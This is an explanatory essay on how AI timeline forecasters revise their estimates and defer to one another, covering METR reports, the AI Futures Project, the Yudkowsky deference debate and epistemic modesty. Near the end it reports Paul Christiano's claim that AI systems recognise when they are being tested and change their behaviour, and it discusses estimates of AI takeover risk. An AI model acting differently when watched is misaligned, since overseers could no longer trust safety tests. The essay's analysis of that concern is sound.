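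A rational forecaster's next revision should not be predictable from her last one, and this is a standard test of whether people are revising sensibly. If she gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance but expects to say 50% next month, she already has reason to say 50% today. A run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that people are taking in evidence too slowly, perhaps because they are waiting for others to move. Frequent reversals suggest overreaction. The test works better on the probability of AGI by a fixed year than on median dates, which tend to drift later whenever time passes without AGI. Some of the movement in 2025 was therefore predictable without being a sign of poor revising.

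This test has no clear result, because the compilation contains only three swings (sooner, later, sooner) and a dozen people reacting to the same news don't count as a dozen independent trials. People who move at the same time may have seen the same evidence rather than copied one another, so the reasons they gave are more informative than the timing.

Most of those reasons concern AI systems. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that AI might by then complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time. The length of task that AI could handle doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but there was no very large jump.

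The AI Futures Project has documented its changes of mind in more detail than most. It is the group behind AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the authors had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reversed part of this change. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The authors cited new measurements by the evaluator METR suggesting that the length of coding task AI can complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they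 had assumed. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

Members of the group do defer to one another. In its next update, in summer 2026, Kokotajlo assumed that the speedup from AI coding help was growing more slowly than Anthropic's staff surveys implied, partly because Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought so. But a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together over several years, and one author agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and read the same data, so their disagreement is decent evidence that neither simply adopts the other's date.

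The largest joint move came in November 2026, after METR reported from inside Anthropic that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) name that report as the biggest single reason for their change in forecasts. A model they had used gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speedup that large by then. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company reaches that milestone roughly when it would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

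Other forecasters updated in the same fortnight. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards shorter timelines because AI was already speeding up research more than he had realised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but thought that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months. If he is right, these forecasters fail the revision test, because an attentive observer could have predicted which way they would update. They may have had good reason to discount the companies' claims about themselves until an outside evaluator confirmed them. Either way, many forecasts now depend on METR's report and will be wrong together if it is wrong.

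Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but decided in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were updating too quickly. METR's report measures how much AI is speeding up AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that beats experts at nearly everything, and METR had no evidence on that step.

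These reversals are hard to reconcile with a one-way cascade in which early enthusiasts led everyone else to ever-shorter timelines. People who had shortened their timelines in 2023 lengthened them in 2025, citing new results. But the reversals don't rule out copying, because cascades break easily when public news arrives, and a crowd that follows a few respected forecasters will change direction when they do. I think forecasters were responding to shared evidence, since most of the revisions cite it, but we don't know how many would have interpreted it the same way without seeing how others had reacted.

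### Were forecasters wrong in the same direction?

Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. The organisers recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, and half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. The respondents' median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly good. The median forecast for a set of very hard maths problems was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low for cybersecurity tasks (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high for fixing real software bugs (88%, against 81%).

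Their revenue forecasts were much less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI attributed part of this shared error to the survey's starting figure, a simpler explanation than herding. The survey gave everyone a figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI revenue from August 2024 and was already out of date. Many respondents then multiplied it by the two- or threefold growth they expected. With a starting figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given $19.2 billion. The rest of the error came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year, which surprised almost everyone.

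Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern when he scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to 75%.

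Shared errors like these don't prove herding, because independent people who extrapolate the same trend will all miss the same change in it. The S test can't settle the question, because shared errors cancel out of it. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A good record on next year's benchmarks is therefore a weak reason to adopt somebody's AGI date.

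## How much do effective altruists and rationalists defer on AI, and should they?

Few people with views about AI publish forecasting models and revisions. Many of the others get their views from two overlapping communities: effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and rationalists, who gather around the forum LessWrong and share an interest in reasoning well. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quote a timeline have formed an independent impression. If so, they may all be updating on one another's views even though those views come from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

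One commenter on the post reported a similar case from 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI was about to reach a certain capability. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so, and the belief turned out to have come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later Hassabis was proved right, so deferring to him worked. But anyone who had treated these statements as a dozen independent judgements would have been much too confident.

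Suppose someone starts at even odds on AGI by 2035, and three friends each report odds of 3 to 1 in favour. If the friends weighed separate evidence, the odds multiply to 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If all three got their odds from the same podcast, the right answer is still 3 to 1, or 75%. Treating the friends as independent in that case would make the chance of being wrong look like less than 4% when it is 25%.

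Usually people's sources overlap only in part. If n people make errors of the same typical size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent opinions:

effective number of opinions = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A hundred forecasters whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 are equivalent to about nine independent ones (100/10.9). Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten at a correlation of 0.1 and two at 0.5. The correlation for AGI dates is unknown because the errors can't be measured yet, but it would be surprising if it were as low as 0.1 among people who read the same forums.

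### Whom do they defer to?

Clarke also used the post to advertise a survey on whom people deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered in October 2022. The top two answers were the respondent's own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing power needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain in her "bio anchors" report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Each was at least twice as common as any answer below them. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down.

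A handful of names dominated, much as Clarke had feared. The organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report in a single cluster because they relied on similar assumptions and arguments. Averaging the three people's dates would therefore count some of those assumptions three times.

The popularity of "my own impression" is harder to interpret. Anyone could take the survey, and people who had worked out their own view had more reason to. These communities also admire independent thinking, so respondents may have overstated their own even though the survey was anonymous. The survey didn't specify how much work makes a view one's own, so somebody who had spent half an hour adjusting Cotra's model could have answered either way. Some of the people named less often probably also deferred to those named more often. All of this suggests more deference than the answers show,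 though a sample of 91 volunteers is not enough to estimate how much more.

In an exchange from before the recent run of AI progress, Kokotajlo argued that information cascades were one of the main reasons timelines in these communities were as long as they were. In an informal poll on one of his posts, people's independent impressions put AGI sooner than their all-things-considered views did. He added that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet for fear of spreading dangerous information, and that the wider public found short timelines crazier than long ones. The person he was arguing with feared a cascade toward short timelines, since hardly anyone had published a solid defence of them.

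Kokotajlo's evidence is weak, as he said himself. The poll shows that deference was moving his readers towards later dates. That would be a cascade only if the people they deferred to were mostly deferring too. If those people had reached later dates on their own, his readers were giving weight to independent opinions. The shift towards shorter timelines since then is consistent with Kokotajlo's view of AI, but it doesn't show why other people had disagreed with him.

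### How much weight does Yudkowsky deserve?

The most heated argument about deference concerned Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to develop the case that misaligned AI could kill everyone. His April 2022 essay "Death with Dignity" treated that outcome as virtually certain. Garfinkel (2022) responded in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He worried that newcomers were more frightened than they needed to be because they were copying Yudkowsky's views, either directly or through "deference cascades". His own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage.

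Garfinkel based his case on Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding a deep insight and writing an AI that could rapidly improve itself with little computing power. AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power. Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better.

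Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that anyone breaking new ground has to accept a mixed record. He argued that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. He thought that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, so originality should count for more than calibration (whether the things someone calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time). Judging people by calibration would also favour those who report something close to the consensus, so the community would end up deferring to people who were themselves deferring.

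That last point is good, but Ngo also said that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this was better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post. The shift supports Yudkowsky only if arguments or events caused it, and Garfinkel had complained that many people moved because of Yudkowsky himself.

The exact probability also matters for some decisions. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of a funder choosing between AI and biosecurity. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic helps in only one world in 10,000, compared with half of all worlds if the risk is 50%. A funder who copies the higher number will therefore value the biosecurity work 5,000 times less.

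Ngo answered that people shouldn't take a single number out of someone's worldview. Yudkowsky's high estimate of the risk came with a low estimate of how much money could reduce it, so a funder who adopted only the first would be following a plan that nobody had recommended. Ngo went on to propose that a person work out what each worldview implies they should do, weight it by how well its past advice would have worked, and look for a compromise. Shah thought this was reasonable but noted that the weights still matter, since cutting one adviser's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 redirects a fifth of the budget. Ngo's method also requires a record of past advice and its results, and there is hardly any such record for preventing AI catastrophe.

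After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded he hadn't supported his main claim well enough. He had never really weighed Yudkowsky's bad predictions against his originality and his years of work on the subject. He also said he should have explained how he found his examples, which came to mind after he read old papers and mailing lists for another purpose. In hindsight, he would have added caveats to one example, about arguments from the mathematics of rational choice, or dropped it. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that being first to an idea doesn't make someone the best judge of it, since a pioneer may be attached to the theory or may have been early only because he was too confident.

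He also stood by his best evidence that people were deferring at all, which was that "Death with Dignity" had caused a big reaction despite containing no significant new arguments. He couldn't imagine the same essay having that effect under another name. The reaction does show that Yudkowsky's opinion commanded attention, but not how far anyone's risk estimate moved, because nobody had recorded estimates before and after. Some readers may have been upset by the tone, or by the news that a leading figure had given up hope, without changing their own numbers. Yudkowsky published a long list of his arguments soon afterwards, so surveys before the essay, between the two pieces and after the second could have separated the effect of his belief from that of his reasons.

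### Is modesty the better policy?

The quarrel about one man raises the general question of how much anyone should trust their own judgement. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) takes an extreme position, that people should give their own view no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After sharing all their reasons, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and over thousands of trees he would be more accurate this way than if he favoured either of them. Adam can't improve on 60% by going back to his own reasons, because his 80% already takes them into account. On this view, Adam should adopt the experts' view where they know far more than he does, and should have little confidence in any answer where they disagree.

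Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also from 2017. He argued that whole professions can stay wrong when nobody inside them gains by fixing the mistake, and that a careful outsider can sometimes tell. He suspected that modesty owes some of its popularity to self-doubt and anxiety about status, though he thought people should judge the idea on its merits before psychoanalysing its supporters. Lewis reasonably asks anyone who wants to overrule the experts, "How are you better?" Showing that economists are biased doesn't show that an amateur is less biased. In Lewis's experience, even celebrated contrarians are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not, though he offers no tally, so this is only an impression.

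Deferring on AI is hard because it is unclear who the experts are. The median machine learning researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 5%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate for catastrophe is 25%, and Yudkowsky's is close to 100%. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, points out that there is no neutral way to choose among forecasters. Picking superforecasters favours a general track record, picking the heads of AI companies favours inside information, and picking LessWrong favours that community's habits of reasoning. The post's author half-seriously considered rolling a die to select a forecaster and planning a career around the result, but decided to study the arguments instead.

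Lewis recognises that it can be hard to tell which experts to defer to. He supposes that in the early 1940s, experts on explosives would have ruled out a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project knew better. Choosing between those groups takes some understanding of the physics. Deferring to experts on AI likewise requires knowing enough about AI to tell whose expertise is relevant, so a person who defers is still partly relying on her own judgement.

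*Ingroup deference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if effective altruists held unusual beliefs on a question from the very start, a member should adjust towards what outsiders think, because the group's agreement may mostly reflect who joined. A commenter objected that effective altruists had always been open to ideas that sounded like science fiction, and should be trusted more because such ideas keep coming true. The commenter has a point about taking AI seriously early, but that record is much weaker evidence about whether the risk of extinction is 5% or 50%.

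People also go along with a view for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written about deference among effective altruists, distinguishes deferring to someone who probably knows better from deferring to authority so that a group can act together. An employee can plan around her manager's assumption that AGI will arrive by 2030 without believing it. The two kinds of deference are easy to confuse, especially if the organisation prefers staff who share its outlook, and a working assumption can become a sincere belief without anyone offering evidence for it. Cotton-Barratt suggests that groups state such assumptions openly and leave people free to doubt them.

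Whether someone should defer depends largely on what they need the answer for. A donor with an evening to spare will do better by relying on people who have studied the question for years. But as Lewis acknowledges, a community where everyone deferred would discover nothing, because somebody has to examine the evidence that the others rely on. People who make AI their career are the obvious candidates to do that.

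### Does it help to say who you're deferring to?

Lewis also shows how modesty can go wrong when people don't explain their numbers. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% confidence that the tree is an oak out of respect for Adam, who stays at 80%. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, averages his figure with theirs and gets 60%. The three independent impressions average only 53%, but Charlie has counted Adam's one and a half times. If Charlie then announces 60%, a fourth person who averages the published figures will arrive at 67%, even though two of the three people who examined the tree initially thought it probably wasn't an oak.

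The remedy is for people to publish their independent impressions, which others can safely combine, and to use their all-things-considered views for their own decisions. Those who have no independent impression can say so. Clarke suggests, for example, telling people that a date is simply Cotra's and that she seemed to have studied the question hardest.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI risk since the mid-2010s, wishes he had admitted when he was deferring. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he recalls that when people asked in 2016 why he studied decision theory, he gave an elaborate strategic justification, although his main reason was that Yudkowsky worked on it. He thinks this sort of deference led the whole field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. He also suspects that people agree less than they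 seem to that AGI will arrive within a decade. If people named their sources, critics could answer those sources directly. His companion post, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, adds that someone who admits to deferring can then explore the reasons for a view without pretending to have come up with it.

The researcher Wei Dai doubted that disclosure would have been enough. He said Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious to him at the time, and he had argued against them in public. He thought people planning to spend their careers on AI risk could have studied the strategy for themselves. Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these strategic questions could take a career to master, and that he couldn't have done that when he was just starting out.

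Another commenter on Clarke's post described a deeper limitation of separate reporting. When a trusted person says that AGI is near and gives technical reasons, the listener may think she is responding to the reasons when she is using them as an excuse to defer to him. She also hears only a selection of the arguments. The speaker might have left out counterarguments, and she may have met him only because she went looking for people who think about short timelines. Clarke answered that being persuaded by an argument isn't deference as these communities use the word, and that independent impressions are supposed to take other people's arguments into account.

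Clarke is right about the definition, but it doesn't solve the statistical problem. If a hundred people sincerely accept the same argument and it is wrong, they will all be wrong. Reporting independent impressions stops people from counting conclusions twice, but the correlation in the formula stays high as long as everybody hears the same arguments. It also helps to say where the arguments came from. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the rationalist writer Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and cites METR's measurements among his reasons. A reader who knows that the AI Futures Project also relies on METR's measurements can see that the two forecasts rest partly on the same evidence.

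Some forecasters already adjust what they publish. In a 2026 discussion of timelines, one gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and said these figures were closer to an independent impression, to avoid deference cascades. Accounting for other people's views would have widened the distribution and moved the median later, the same direction as in Kokotajlo's poll. Having talked to so many people, the forecaster also found it hard to separate an independent impression from others' views, and most people may be unable to honestly give separate estimates with and without deference.

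### What can a listener infer from an expert's number?

Recent forecasts by Paul Christiano, one of the people whom respondents named most often in 2022, offer a test of deference. He used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and has just joined the board of its foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Several numbers then circulated within days. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) led with the one-year figure. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the three-year figure, which assumes that AI companies fail to take proactive steps. The podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow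 the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

Two months earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He judged current models to be low-risk.

The four figures cover different events over different periods, so they don't show that experts' estimates range from 10% to 50%, or that Christiano contradicted himself. An AI could be able to overthrow a government without doing so, and a takeover need not kill everyone. The three-year figure also applies only if companies don't act, so it isn't a plain forecast. Three of the four figures come from Christiano, and repeating them in headlines doesn't add independent estimates.

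A listener can reasonably infer that two well-placed people are seriously worried, which matters to anyone who had assumed insiders were relaxed. It should matter less to people who already deferred to Christiano, unless his estimate has changed. If he was relying on METR's November report from inside Anthropic, as other forecasters did that month, people who had already taken the report into account should update even less. Listeners can't tell from the number alone whether his estimate has changed or whether he relied on the report.

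His arguments are more useful, because listeners can check them without deferring to him. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his claim that AI systems can recognise when people are testing them and change their behaviour. If that is right, good results on safety tests are less reassuring than they look.

In practice, people respond to the speaker and the argument together. The day after the podcast came out, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that his timelines had already been getting shorter and that the podcast had shortened them further. He cited Christiano's standing in the field and then went through Christiano's reasoning. His readers can't tell how much each influenced him, and those who had already heard the podcast shouldn't count his revision as a second opinion.
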